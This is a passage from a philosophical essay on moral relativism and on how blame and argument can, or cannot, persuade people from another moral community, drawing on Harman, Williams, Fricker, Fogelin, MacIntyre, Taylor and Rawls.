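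He thinks people normally intend their reasons to apply beyond their own community, and he quotes the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote that speakers who claim to be right "transcend the provincial standards of a merely particular community". Someone who says that Hannah Arendt is admirable for her insight into modern statecraft is offering that insight as a reason for anyone to admire Arendt, not just reporting what people admire in Greenwich Village. The speaker also thinks less of those who remain unmoved by it.

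A relativist can accept this description of what people are trying to do but deny that they succeed. Someone can address an argument to everyone without giving everyone a reason to agree, and Kauppinen admits that his objection isn't decisive. But it has a consequence for persuasion. If a village elder defends a custom by saying that any sensible person would see the point of it, he has made a claim about foreigners as well as neighbours, and he has to answer a sensible foreigner who doesn't see the point. He could avoid this by saying only "That is how we do things here", but many defenders of a custom would be reluctant to claim so little for it.

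### The reformer's problem

Consensus accounts have particular trouble with people who reject a norm of their own society. Harman imagines another slave society, whose moral agreement contains nothing against slavery. Suppose a woman there called Ruth tells the owners that it is wrong of them to keep slaves. By the only agreement in force, she is mistaken. After she campaigns for thirty years and most people come to agree with her, the same accusation becomes true, but only because she persuaded them. Until then, the slave owners were in the right. So Ruth cannot say that she was right all along, which is what most of us want to say about the people who first opposed slavery.

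Harman has a partial reply. The agreement that matters is an agreement in intentions, and people can be wrong about what their intentions commit them to, so a lone abolitionist in the society that believed the myth about subhuman slaves would have been right from the start. Harman also thinks a society like Ruth's is unlikely to exist, because protecting some people and not others is somewhat arbitrary, and people who reason about what to do look for coherence in their principles. Yet he says inertia competes with coherence, and he uses this to explain why people object to cruelty to animals only weakly and inconsistently. A community might therefore keep its slaves for a very long time without much discomfort.

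If Ruth's society does exist, Harman would let her call slavery unjust and say that it ought to be abolished, since these are not inner judgements. But he would not let her tell a slave owner that he is doing wrong. This is a serious loss for a reformer, who usually wants to accuse particular people of wrongdoing.

Velleman offers Ruth even less support, because on his account she can justify her view only by appealing to attitudes her neighbours already share. He leaves revolutionary change for discussion elsewhere. He does think some ways of life are more advanced than others because they make it easier for people to understand themselves and one another. Ruth might be ahead of her time by that measure, but he says explicitly that the measure is not a moral one.

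Sodoma (2019), in *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, attributes part of the difficulty to the habit of picturing communities as complete and harmonious, which makes it hard to see how their norms could change. She argues that relativists can do without this picture. A real slave society would contain slaves who resent their condition, owners with doubts and perhaps a sect that refuses to own anybody, so some people would agree with Ruth before she won over the majority. This makes Ruth's position easier, but somebody has to decide whose agreement counts.

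### Ninety per cent of a village, forty per cent of a nation

Velleman writes as if everybody belonged to exactly one community with clear borders. He acknowledges that this is false but defends it as a helpful idealisation. The idealisation is less helpful when two communities overlap and disagree.

Suppose a village of 1,000 people lies in a nation of a million. By village custom, when a man dies, his brothers take his house and his widow has to leave. Daniel's brother has just died. The custom is backed by 90 per cent of the village but only 40 per cent of the nation, and the other 60 per cent of the nation think brothers who follow it are doing wrong. For simplicity, say that a community has agreed on something when more than half of its members accept it.

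Daniel may take the house if the relevant community is the village, but not if it is the nation. If it is the whole continent, where 55 per cent of people might back the custom, he may take it again. The widow's prospects if she loses the house are the same in all three cases. The threshold also matters. If an agreement needs two-thirds of the members, the village still has one, but the nation has none for or against the custom.

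The persuader's position also depends on which community counts. Suppose a woman from the capital tells Daniel to leave the house alone. If the village counts, she is an outsider, and according to the pessimistic argument her demand gives him no reason to comply. If the nation counts, she is a fellow member, and the same words remind him of a norm that binds them both.

Harman observes that one person may accept several moralities, which can conflict. He mentions Antigone, who in Sophocles's play owes burial to her brother and obedience to the king who forbids it. On his view, opposite judgements about such a person can both be true. So if Daniel accepts both the village's code and the nation's, he ought to leave the house to the widow under one code and may take it under the other. But if he accepts only the village's code, the nation's does not bind him, however large the majority behind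 it. Harman does not need to draw borders between communities, because what binds Daniel depends on what he accepts. The size of the majority then matters only if Daniel cares about it, which makes the theory much closer to Williams's view of reasons than to a theory of consensus.

Bicchieri's definition offers a more practical answer. Daniel will probably follow the expectations of the people who matter to him, and an investigator could find out who they are by asking him. A persuader could use this information, since she might get him to care more about his cousins in the city and less about the men in the village square. But we can't use the definition to decide what Daniel ought to do, because he may care about the opinions of the wrong people. A designer who wants an AI system to behave as the local community thinks appropriate must also decide which community that is.

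The villagers and the rest of the nation can't settle the matter by a vote either, because they would first have to agree on who could vote. A consensus account therefore needs a principle for deciding which community's consensus counts, and that principle can't get its authority from a consensus.

### A reason for everyone

Harman's *Relativism, Truth, and Testing* describes a version of his outer-space example that he has tried on his students. He asks them to suppose that Martians have no reason whatsoever to refrain from harming humans, and then asks whether it would be wrong of the Martians to harm us. Some students say no. Others say yes, but take it back when he reminds them that the Martians have no reason to refrain. A third kind of student replies that she thought he meant no *selfish* reason, and that she cannot see how the Martians could lack a moral one. Harman takes her answer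 as a strong sign that she is not a relativist. She accepts step 1, that wrongness implies a reason, but denies that such reasons depend on anyone's community.

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard tried to prove that such a student is right. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she starts from the fact that people can step back from their impulses and ask whether to act on them. To act on an impulse, a person has to endorse it, and so regard the act as worth doing. Korsgaard argues that the act is worth doing only because the person, as a being who can reflect and choose, has chosen it. The person must therefore value her own humanity, meaning this capacity for reflective choice. Korsgaard then argues that reasons are essentially public and that people can share them, much as they share the meanings of words. If one person's humanity gives other people reasons, their humanity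 gives her reasons too. The gangster would then be committed to respecting Ortcutt simply by acting for reasons of his own.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith held that what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and that all fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances.

The philosopher Sharon Street tests such theories on Allan Gibbard's imaginary character, the ideally coherent Caligula. His one basic aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He believes nothing false, never contradicts himself and is excellent at choosing means to his end. If moral reasons apply to everyone capable of reasoning, it should be possible to find the mistake in his thinking.

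Korsgaard would say that Caligula values his own humanity and so must value his victims' humanity too. Caligula could agree that he values his own. He could also agree that his victims have reason to run away from him, and he might use this knowledge to guess which door they will choose. But he would deny that their reason to escape gives him any reason to let them go. Korsgaard's argument therefore depends on the claim that reasons are public, meaning that one person's reasons are also reasons for others. That claim is hard to establish, since a person can understand someone else's reason without sharing it.

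Smith would expect Caligula to lose his cruel desire if he became fully rational, but it isn't clear why that would happen. Learning more about suffering usually makes people kinder, but Caligula enjoys other people's suffering and would be delighted to learn more about it. Smith can't define a rational person as someone who cares about others, because that would assume what he set out to prove. If Caligula can be both fully rational and cruel, other people's reasons not to be cruel are also in doubt, since Smith holds that reasons exist only if all fully rational people would converge on the same desires.

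Street accepts the unwelcome conclusion that Caligula has reason to torture people. She adds that the rest of us would have every reason to stop him, and that our reactions to him are a poor guide because a being with only this aim would be so unlike any human. A universalist may answer that he is much surer that it is wrong for Caligula to torture people than of any theory of reasons. That confidence is a respectable reason to reject Street's theory, but it doesn't identify Caligula's mistake.

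Settling this debate either way would do little to help a persuader. If Korsgaard is right, Caligula has a reason to stop torturing people, but he could understand every step of her proof and continue anyway. If Street is right, he has no such reason, and he is beyond persuasion mainly because her example gives him only one aim. Real people care about many things. Even the historical Caligula is said to have been devoted to his sister Drusilla, so a persuader could have started by appealing to that devotion.

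## What can blame do to someone who does not accept the standard?

People who object to a practice often argue with those who take part in it and also blame them. Ruth, the lone abolitionist in Harman's slave society, would surely get angry with the owners. To blame someone is to find fault with them, usually with some resentment or indignation. Many philosophers think this kind of blame is addressed to the wrongdoer, much as a request or an order is, which raises the question of what it can do to someone who does not share the blamer's standards.

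### Blame as a demand

In *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted two attitudes we can take towards a person. In the participant attitude, we treat him as someone we have a relationship with, and we respond to his good or ill will with gratitude, resentment or forgiveness. In the objective attitude, we treat him as someone to manage, cure or train. Suppose a man throws a plate at his sister. She will resent it if he meant to hurt her, but if she finds he is delirious with fever, she will move the plates and call a doctor.

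*Properly Proleptic Blame* (Bagley 2017) quotes Gary Watson, who held that resentment expresses a "demand for reasonable regard", addressed to someone capable of understanding it. If so, blaming a person who cannot understand the demand is like shouting orders in a language he doesn't speak. A complete outsider seems to be in that position. A persuader who accepted this would have to stop blaming him and take the objective attitude, perhaps by locking him up or paying him to behave, and would then no longer be persuading him.

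But most outsiders understand blame. The gangster who has orders to kill Ortcutt knows what his critics want and why, but he doesn't care. So Watson's condition, taken literally, excludes very few adults in any community. Blame looks pointless only under a stricter condition, that the target must be able to come to accept the demand.

Watson himself discussed a case that seems to count against this approach. He noted that the murderer Robert Harris's heartlessness made him useless as a partner in moral conversation, yet it strengthened people's reactions to him. Bagley replies that people may have been addressing their outrage to one another. People who condemn another community often do this too. A speaker who denounces a foreign government's floggings at a rally in her own capital may strengthen her audience's opposition to flogging without reaching anyone who carries it out.

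### Williams's proleptic mechanism

Williams thought that blame could sometimes reach people who had no reason to behave differently at the time. In this proleptic blame, the blamer treats the target as already having a reason, which may help the target come to have it. Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, describes a similar use of trust, in which a parent hands a not very trustworthy teenager the car keys and says she trusts him, which may make him more trustworthy.

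Tsai's main example is a man who barges into a colleague's office without knocking. Call them Leo and Julia, and suppose that Leo grew up in a house where nobody knocked. The mechanism then works as follows:

1. When Leo walks in, nothing he cares about makes Julia's privacy a reason to knock.
2. Julia tells him angrily that he should have knocked. She speaks as if he had a reason to.
3. Leo respects Julia and wants her to respect him. Her anger shows him what she expects.
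4. Leo now has a reason to knock, because he will lose her respect if he doesn't. What Julia said may have been false of him when he walked in, but Williams wrote that "in a way it has now become true".

Step 3 is essential. Without the wish for Julia's respect, Leo would learn only that she dislikes interruptions.

Williams contrasted blame with advice. If a friend stops Leo in the corridor and tells him he has a reason to knock, her advice may help to make this true by the time he reaches the door. Julia's rebuke concerns a moment already past, so it rests on what Williams called a fiction. He thought this fiction could help draw people into a shared moral life without force, but could also do harm, for instance by leading people to mistake their own fear and resentment for the requirements of the moral law.

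So far, Leo has gained only a reason to stay on good terms with Julia. Tsai admits that this is a moral second-best. He compares it with teaching a small child to share by threatening her with a time-out. She shares at first to avoid the punishment, and her parents hope that with practice she will come to see that sharing is fair. Leo might likewise start knocking to please Julia and later come to care about her privacy for its own sake.

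### Blame that aims at remorse

Miranda Fricker's *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014) gives this mechanism a central place in a general account of blame. She thinks the basic form is "communicative blame", in which someone tells a wrongdoer, with feeling, that he is at fault. Suppose your neighbours promised to look after your dog for a weekend and never walked him. Fricker argues that your blame aims to make them feel remorse, which she defines as a painful perception of the wrong one has done. They would not feel remorse in this sense if they were sorry only because you now refuse to water their plants.

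If the neighbours feel remorse, they come closer to seeing the neglect as you do, and they gain a reason to walk the dog next time. Fricker thinks the point of blame is to bring people closer together in both respects. When the neighbours see nothing wrong with leaving a dog indoors for two days, she relies on Williams's mechanism to start this process.

The two sides can also come closer because the blamer changes her mind. In another of Fricker's examples, a woman tells her closest friend that something he said was disloyal, and he replies that he is entitled to his own opinions. She may decide she was making a fuss about nothing. So a missionary who blames islanders for their customs might be the one who changes his mind.

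Bagley doubts that a wish for respect can do what Fricker wants. He observes that we feel insulted when people apologise by saying they wouldn't have done it if they had known how much it bothered us, because they are ignoring why it bothered us. They may be like a pupil who wears the school colours on match day to avoid disappointing the star quarterback. Bagley argues that if a wrongdoer could have seen the point by thinking about it, the wish merely gives him an incentive to think, as a promise of ice cream would. If he could not have seen it, the wish changes him much as a bump on the head might.

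The comparison with a bump on the head seems too harsh. If Leo starts paying attention to closed doors because he wants Julia's respect, he may notice that she takes her difficult phone calls behind one. He has then learned something about privacy, even if he learned it out of vanity. But Bagley is right that the wish for respect cannot fully explain remorse. How much this matters depends on what the persuader wants, since vanity is enough if Julia only wants Leo to knock.

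*The self-effacing functionality of blame* (Queloz, 2020) gives a further reason why blame has to draw attention to the wrong itself. Queloz imagines a blamer who cares nothing for some moral consideration but wants other people to respond to it because life goes better when they do. She can regard her blame as a useful tool, but her target can't accept it because it is useful. The blame hasn't worked until he cares about the consideration, and once he does, he will think he deserved the blame for what he did, whether or not it was useful. Queloz concludes that people must normally think blame is justified by something other than its usefulness, or it will only browbeat them. A colonial official who scolds villagers about a custom because it complicates his paperwork will therefore have to convince them that something is wrong with the custom.

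### Bagley's dilemma

Bagley argues that angry blame is puzzling even between people who know each other well. Suppose a man has ignored a moral consideration. If he would appreciate it after deliberating soundly from the motives he already has, he has made a mistake, so it should be enough to give him the facts or help him control himself, and hostility seems unnecessary. If he wouldn't, he is what Williams called a hard case. Bagley thinks that if we keep caring about such a person's recognition, we are hurt by the lack of something he cannot give, and this gives him a kind of power. So it seems that angry blame is never appropriate.

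Bagley's main example comes from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Margaret asks her husband, Henry Wilcox, to let her sister Helen spend her last night in England at his first wife's old cottage. Henry refuses because Helen has had a lover. But Henry was unfaithful to his first wife, and Margaret has forgiven him. She seizes his hands, calls him stupid, hypocritical and cruel, and demands that he see the connection. Henry stammers that the two cases are different, but he cannot yet say how. Then he accuses her of attempting blackmail and refuses again. Margaret lets go of his hands, and the next time she sees him she says she is leaving him.

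On Bagley's reading, when Margaret began to speak, Henry's values were too vague to settle what he should do about Helen. He cared about his family, his authority and common humanity, and he was neither making a mistake nor a hard case. Bagley compares this vagueness to that of the word "bald". Jean-Luc Picard, the captain in *Star Trek*, is bald on every reasonable way of making the word precise, and his predecessor Captain Kirk is bald on none. Joe Biden is bald on some and not on others, so it is indeterminate whether he is bald. Similarly, a consideration definitely gives Henry a reason of a certain weight only if it does so on every acceptable way of making his values precise. Some of these ways favour letting Helen stay and others favour turning her away.

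So Henry *could* have come to agree with Margaret through sound deliberation, but it isn't true that he *would* have. Bagley imagines that the evening light might have struck Margaret so that Henry really looked at her for the first time, and his change of heart would then have been as true to his values as his refusal was. Bagley thinks this explains why Margaret, in her anger, cares about Henry's response, since he might agree with her, but is also hostile, since he might not.

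De Mesel (2020), in *Addressed Blame and Hostility*, accepts that angry blame is proleptic but disputes this account of the hostility. He argues that his readiness to oppose anyone who hurts his daughter doesn't justify hostility towards people who merely might hurt her. On his view, Margaret is accusing Henry of having bad values, with a chance to appeal, rather than asking an open question about them. This reading fits her words much better. It is also compatible with Bagley's point about vague values, because Henry may not settle what his values are until he answers the charge.

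It is easier to persuade someone from another community when her values are vague. The Kikuyu mother may care about both the custom and her daughter's health and never have had to decide which matters more. If so, there may be no fact yet about whether she has most reason to have her daughter cut. A visitor who gets her to think about which matters more can help settle the question without giving her any new value.

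But blame can also lead an undecided person to settle on the wrong priority. Henry might have relented if nobody had pressed him, or if Margaret had caught him in a better mood. Once she had accused him, he decided that his rights as owner and husband came first. An angry visitor may likewise lead the mother to decide that loyalty to her people matters most, making her harder for the next visitor to persuade. Experiments on criticism by outsiders can show how often this happens.

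### When blame should fail across communities

These accounts imply that blame will probably fail if the target doesn't want the blamer's respect. Ortcutt's widow can rage at the gangster, and he will shrug, because he only wants the respect of the "family". Fricker notes that blame may work better when it comes from someone the wrongdoer respects more, and Tsai adds that a wrongdoer may care what onlookers think. If the gangster's boss despised men who shoot bank managers, his blame might succeed where the widow's failed. An outsider may therefore achieve more by finding a respected insider who agrees with her.

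According to Tsai, the less two people's values overlap, the more blame has to rely on the target's wish for the blamer's respect. Yet people mostly want respect from those they respect, and shared values are a common reason for respecting someone. So the target is least likely to have this wish when blame most depends on it. People can still admire foreigners for other reasons, such as their learning or courage. A rancher may value the good opinion of a vet who once saved his herd, even if he thinks her views on eating meat are absurd.

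Blame should also fail to produce remorse when nothing the target cares about could lead him to appreciate the moral point. Imagine an islander who admires the missionary as a sailor and wants his good opinion, but cares nothing for the men he scalps. He may respond to blame by hiding the scalps whenever the missionary's ship is in the harbour. Tsai points out that someone can belong to a moral community and still be unable to see the interests of a certain race or class as reasons. So the islander may be a hard case with his enemies but respond readily to blame for cheating his brother.

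Finally, blame should fail if the target thinks the blamer has no standing, or right, to blame him. People often deny standing to hypocrites and to those they see as meddling, but this does not show that the accusation is false. When Margaret tells Henry that he has done what Helen did, she attacks his standing to condemn Helen without proving that Helen did nothing wrong. Henry complains that blackmail is not a pretty weapon for a wife to use against her husband, which lets him dismiss the rebuke without answering it.

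A person can admire someone and still deny her standing to judge him. A distinction that Tsai borrows from the philosopher Stephen Darwall helps explain this. Appraisal respect is esteem that people earn by their character or conduct. Recognition respect means treating someone as entitled to make claims on you. Leo wants Julia's appraisal respect, but he must also give her recognition respect if he is to accept her as a judge of his behaviour. A minister might admire a foreign judge's learning and still tell her that his country's prisons are none of her business. She could try to gain standing in his eyes by first criticising her own country's prisons, or by speaking at the request of prisoners in his, but he may still refuse to listen.

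### Is proleptic blame manipulation?

Tsai also worries about what happens when proleptic blame succeeds. He compares the mugger's "Your money or your life" with "Comply with my moral expectations or lose my respect". Both change a person's reasons by attaching a penalty to one of his options. Suppose two friends are choosing a restaurant, and one says she won't respect the other if they have fast food. Tsai thinks this would be manipulative, and in one way worse than threatening to go hungry, because our sense of our own worth depends partly on other people's respect. He concludes that proleptic blame comes closer to manipulation and coercion when it succeeds with people whose values are very different from the blamer's, though he does not claim that it is either.

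Tsai considers the reply, on the blamer's behalf, that hardly anyone is moved by reasons alone and that people often need one another's help to notice moral reasons at all. A man who objects to a homophobic joke in front of his friends may also suffer socially for it, which suggests that he takes the joker seriously. Tsai thinks proleptic blame is more objectionable when the blamer knowingly exploits the target's wish for respect than when she is simply angry.

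Julia's rebuke passes one part of the earlier test for manipulation, because Leo risks nothing worse than her poor opinion if he ignores it. Whether it also passes the part about honesty depends on what she believes. If she thinks everyone has a reason to respect privacy, she is speaking sincerely, even if Williams is right and she is mistaken. If she agrees with Williams and knows that Leo had no such reason, she is telling him something she believes to be false in order to change him. Someone who believes in universal moral reasons can therefore use proleptic blame honestly more easily than someone who understands how it works.

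Honest blame can still do harm. Fricker describes a fundamentalist father who firmly believes that his daughters should not be educated. If one of them wants to study but cares about his approval, his blame may gradually lead her to share his reasons. Between communities, this mechanism probably favours the morality of the more prestigious one, whether or not that morality is better, since more people want the respect of its members.

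### Blaming people who could not have known better

Williams thought that moral judgement loses its point when the outlook being judged is distant enough from our own, a view he called the relativism of distance. He questioned the point of imagining ourselves as "Kant at the court of King Arthur", disapproving of the injustices there. He distinguished real from notional confrontations between moral outlooks. A confrontation is real if a group from one side could adopt the other outlook, live by it in their actual circumstances and keep their hold on reality. Otherwise it is notional, and Williams held that words such as "right" and "wrong" are then out of place. Nobody today can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, so we need not judge their outlooks.

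This doctrine does not protect living communities, because Williams thought that all confrontations between cultures in the modern world are real. He objected that ordinary relativism always comes too early or too late. Two peoples don't need it before they meet, and once they have met, there is "a new 'we' to be negotiated" and they have to find some way of dealing with each other.

Fricker (2010), in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, argues that Williams' distinction between real and notional confrontations does not divide cases where he wanted it to. A group of Western liberals could not authentically take up the moral outlook of a Yemeni village in their own country, so by his definition that confrontation is notional. Our confrontation with the Victorians is notional for the same reason, yet Williams never said we can't judge them. Fricker's more basic objection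 is that whether we could take up an outlook has nothing to do with whether we may judge it. We can find out what a past society did, understand what it meant to them, and still think it unjust. This objection seems decisive, because a person can see what is wrong with a feud without being able to join one.

Fricker proposes a narrower view that applies only to blame. If people's place in history or their culture prevented them from seeing that an act was wrong, we should not blame them for it, though we can still say it was wrong. She suggests that we feel "moral-epistemic disappointment" in them instead. This is still a criticism of particular people for particular acts, but it takes account of which moral ideas were common around them.

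Ruth can therefore say that slavery was wrong from the start, which Harman's theory would not let her say. In the first years of her campaign, when hardly anyone around the owners had ever questioned slavery, she should be disappointed in them and explain her objection. A single critic is not enough to make a new moral idea routine, so an owner who has heard her speak once may still deserve only disappointment. Thirty years later, when most of his neighbours agree with her, he can no longer use the excuse that nobody thought that way, and she may blame him. Her blame is also more likely to work by then, because he could lose his neighbours' respect.

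## Can someone be reasoned from one morality into another?

Ruth cannot shame the slave owners with their neighbours' opinion until some of the neighbours agree with her, so she has to win over the first few another way. She would presumably like to use argument, but an argument needs premises the listener accepts, and some philosophers think people with very different moralities share too few of them for argument to begin.

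### Fogelin's thesis

The American philosopher Robert Fogelin begins *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985) with a squabble about shopping. A man says he is taking a particular road because he wants to pick up the fish last. His companion tells him to go to the supermarket last, or the ice cream will melt. He objects that the traffic that way is horrible at this time of day, and she replies that it is Saturday. Each remark counts as a reason only because they both know the local roads and prefer fresh fish to spoiled fish, though neither says so.

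Fogelin calls an exchange "normal" when the parties broadly share beliefs and preferences and also agree on how to settle disputes. Two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples last year can look it up. Even rude criticism relies on this common ground. Calling a man pig-headed means that he is resisting reasons he would accept if he had less at stake, which makes no sense if he has never accepted reasons of that kind. Fogelin concludes that as the common ground shrinks, argument becomes impossible, not just inconclusive.

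On his account, a deep disagreement comes from a clash between the underlying principles people argue from. Both sides may be unbiased, consistent and precise. In the abortion debate, they can agree about when the heartbeat begins, when the fetus could survive outside the womb, and even that human life is sacred, but still disagree about the moral status of the fetus. Discussing the underlying principles directly is difficult because they are tied to other beliefs and practices. The belief that a soul enters the fertilised egg at conception, for example, belongs to a religious tradition with its own authorities and ways of living, and a critic would have to argue with all of it.

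Fogelin's other example is racial quotas. Opponents say quotas help some people who never suffered from prejudice and burden others who never gained from it. Defenders reply that one group directed the prejudice against another, so the injured group has a claim against the group that injured it. The two sides could agree on all the history and statistics and still disagree about whether groups can have moral claims. Fogelin admitted he saw no way to settle this.

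### Wittgenstein's missionaries

Fogelin attributes his thesis to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose late notes were published as *On Certainty*. Wittgenstein compared certain propositions to hinges, which must stay fixed so that our questions and doubts can turn on them. He imagined people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. If we call this wrong, he asked, aren't we using our own practice as a base from which to combat theirs? He said he would give these people reasons, but that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion," and he gave the example of missionaries converting natives.

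"Persuasion" here means whatever is left when reasons run out, so it is narrower than O'Keefe's sense. Wittgenstein doesn't say what the missionaries do. Real missionaries preached, but they also learned languages, ran schools, treated the sick and sometimes arrived with soldiers, and these methods have little in common. A more helpful note of Wittgenstein's imagines the philosopher G. E. Moore trying to correct a king who grew up believing that the world began with him. Moore might convert the king, but it would be a special kind of conversion, because the king would come to see the world differently. Wittgenstein adds that people are sometimes convinced of a view by its simplicity or symmetry. A king who changed his mind for that reason would have done so without proof, but also without being brainwashed.

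### Can the parties tell that their disagreement is deep?

Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, asks how people could know that their disagreement is deep in Fogelin's sense. They can hardly find out without arguing. For example, an opponent of quotas may insist that only individuals have moral claims, but also think that Germany owed reparations after the Second World War, including from taxpayers who were children when it ended. If so, he already accepts that one group can owe something to another, and the argument can go on. Fogelin noticed that nearly everyone feels some force in the individualist argument against quotas, which suggests that even defenders of quotas share some common ground with opponents.

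He also concedes that people who disagree deeply usually share much else. He imagines a man who thinks it impious to conserve natural resources because the Second Coming is imminent. We might think this belief completely mad and still trust the man's advice on short-term leases.

Other critics deny that argument needs so much common ground. Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, argues that people can argue fruitfully without sharing a framework of beliefs and commitments. Less may be enough, such as a willingness to answer questions and admit contradictions. Lugg (1986) had already written in *Deep Disagreement and Informal logic* that there was "no cause for alarm". Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agrees with Fogelin, against Lugg, that some disagreements may be impossible to resolve rationally, but thinks a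 single proposition could be enough to cause one. Stevenson's A and B, for example, could agree about everything except whether a stranger's suffering matters.

Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues that deep disagreements can have rational resolutions. For example, both sides might find the arguments inconclusive and suspend judgement. Henderson (2020) objects that Feldman's reply to Fogelin depends on one reading of him, and that another reading concerns the role of common ground in argument. Suspending judgement is also of limited use when people have to act. Two legislators who both decide that they don't know the moral status of the fetus still have to vote on an abortion bill.

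Larry Wright distinguishes two claims that Fogelin does not separate. The modest one is that argument cannot resolve some disputes, and the radical one is that no rational means can. Someone who spends a year nursing the dying may change their mind about euthanasia without hearing a new argument, and it would be odd to call the change irrational. Godden thinks reason does help resolve some deep disagreements, and his *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement* collects cases, mostly from Wittgenstein. The modest claim is therefore much easier to defend, though philosophers still don't agree on what makes a disagreement deep. Alasdair MacIntyre and Charles Taylor tried to explain how a person could move rationally between moralities without a proof that everyone must accept.

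### MacIntyre on a tradition in crisis

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre uses "tradition" to mean a long-running argument within a community about how to live and what to believe. He argues that each tradition has its own standards of reasoning and that there is no neutral standpoint from which to judge between traditions. But he also argues that a tradition can fail by its own standards and that its members can recognize the failure.

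The *Oresteia*, a trilogy of plays by Aeschylus from the fifth century BC, fits this account well. Agamemnon has sacrificed his daughter, and his wife Clytemnestra kills him. Their son Orestes has a duty to avenge his father, so he kills his mother, and the Furies, ancient goddesses of vengeance, hunt him to Athens. There the goddess Athena sets up a court of citizens to try him. The vote is tied, and Orestes goes free.

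Imagine an old man from Orestes's city, Argos, who has always believed that blood must pay for blood. On MacIntyre's account, he could come to prefer the court in the following way:

1. He already has standards for judging his own code. Vengeance is supposed to settle a killing and to make people afraid to commit the next one.
2. The code fails by those standards. Each act of vengeance gives someone else a killing to avenge, and in Orestes's case the code both requires and forbids the same act. The elders reinterpret it several times without success. MacIntyre calls this an epistemological crisis.
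3. The Athenians have a solution. A court that belongs to neither family gives a verdict, and the killing stops.
4. The Athenians can also explain why the code failed. It made every avenger a judge in his own case, so that what one side counted as justice, the other counted as a new murder.

The explanation in step 4 matters because the old man might otherwise think the court succeeded by luck. He now has a reason, by standards he held all along, to think that the Athenians understand killing and punishment better than his own people do. He had to understand the court as Athenians do, which MacIntyre compares to learning a second first language, but he didn't have to become an Athenian first.

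But nothing guarantees that a crisis will come, or that a rival will be able to solve it. MacIntyre drew on the history of science, where Galileo solved problems that had defeated late medieval physics. Supporters of a physical theory have to worry when it keeps making false predictions, but a morality can be cruel and still do everything its supporters want. In Ruth's society, the harvest comes in every year, the owners agree among themselves, and their code is clear about who may whip whom, so she might wait for a crisis that never comes. Even the old man could deny that there was a crisis if he thought honour required endless killing.

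### Taylor on arguing from where the listener stands

In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1993), Taylor criticizes philosophers for expecting moral arguments to start from premises that no rational person could deny. He thinks real moral arguments are ad hominem, in the old sense of addressing a particular person and starting from something that person already accepts. They also compare only two positions. Even if the listener's morality isn't in crisis, the speaker can try to show that moving from one position to the other would be a gain, because it clears up a confusion, removes a contradiction or takes account of something the listener had ignored.

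He gives the example of Joe, who isn't sure whether he loves Anne because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that nobody can love and resent the same person. Once he sees that people can do both, he recognises that he loves her. He doesn't need a definition of love to know that his new view is better, because he reached it by correcting a mistake.

Taylor thinks that moral opponents often leave this kind of opening. Even the Nazis did not usually argue that murder is fine. They claimed that their victims were less than human, or a mortal danger to everyone else. People who need such excuses still accept the rule they are breaking, so a critic can challenge the excuses.

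In the *Oresteia*, the Furies threaten to poison the soil of Athens when the court acquits Orestes. They have warned that if he goes free, nobody will be afraid to kill. Someone following Taylor would start with their fear of unpunished murder rather than tell them that vengeance is barbaric. Athena shares that fear, since she has just advised the citizens never to drive fear out of the city altogether. The persuader could then point out that the Furies never hunted Clytemnestra for killing her husband, because they pursue only those who kill blood relatives. If they really care that killers should not escape, a court would serve that aim better, because the Furies have been ignoring most killers.

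In one of the most famous episodes of persuasion in Greek drama, Athena wins over the Furies, but not by argument alone. She also offers them a shrine and honours in Athens, and makes a veiled threat by mentioning that she knows where Zeus keeps the keys to his thunderbolt. By Elster's standard, that part of the scene is bargaining.

Ruth can apply Taylor's method straight away. If a slave owner says that slaves cannot reason but leaves one of them to run his farm while he is away, she can ask him how he reconciles the two. One weakness of the method is that converts of every kind describe their conversion as a gain. A man who joins a cult will say that he used to be confused and now sees clearly. The best safeguard is to ask whether he could have recognised the confusion before he joined. Even if Ruth never persuades him, the slave owner can check today whether he trusts the judgement of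 the slave he leaves in charge. A recruit cannot make a similar check if he has to join the cult before he can see what was wrong with his old life.

### Rawls on arguing from someone else's doctrine

Sometimes a persuader only wants the listener to accept a common rule, such as religious freedom, for whatever reasons he likes, which requires much less than converting him. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1997) calls one way of doing this "reasoning from conjecture". The persuader starts from what she takes to be the listener's religious or philosophical doctrine, which she doesn't share. She then tries to show him that, despite what he may think, he can endorse a reasonable view of political justice without giving up that doctrine.

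In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other only as long as neither had enough power to impose its own faith. Rawls hoped that believers could instead find reasons for toleration within their faith, and he cites the Muslim scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im as an example. An-Na'im argues that the traditional interpretation of Shari'a relies on Muhammad's later teachings at Medina, which suited the conditions of the seventh century. He thinks the earlier teachings at Mecca are the eternal message of Islam, and that they support religious freedom and the equality of men and women. The Catholic Church did something similar in 1965, when the Second Vatican Council based a right to religious freedom on the dignity of the human person.

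An-Na'im believes his premises, so he is not conjecturing, as an atheist who put the same argument to a Muslim neighbour would be. In *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour*, Wong (2018) gives the example of Bernie Sanders, who spoke in 2015 to about 12,000 people at Liberty University, an evangelical college. Sanders, whom Wong describes as a secularised Jew, quoted Matthew and Amos to argue that Christians should find the gap between rich and poor intolerable. He admitted he was no expert on the Bible. Most of the students kept their conservative views, but several praised his sincerity and a few became supporters.

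### Is it honest to argue from values one does not hold?

Rawls required the speaker to explain her intentions openly and to say that she does not assert the premises she argues from. Wong adds that she must be open to changing her own mind, even if that means giving up her liberal views. Moral reframing, which psychologists have tested in experiments, is less strict, because the speaker can appeal to the listener's values without revealing that she doesn't share them.

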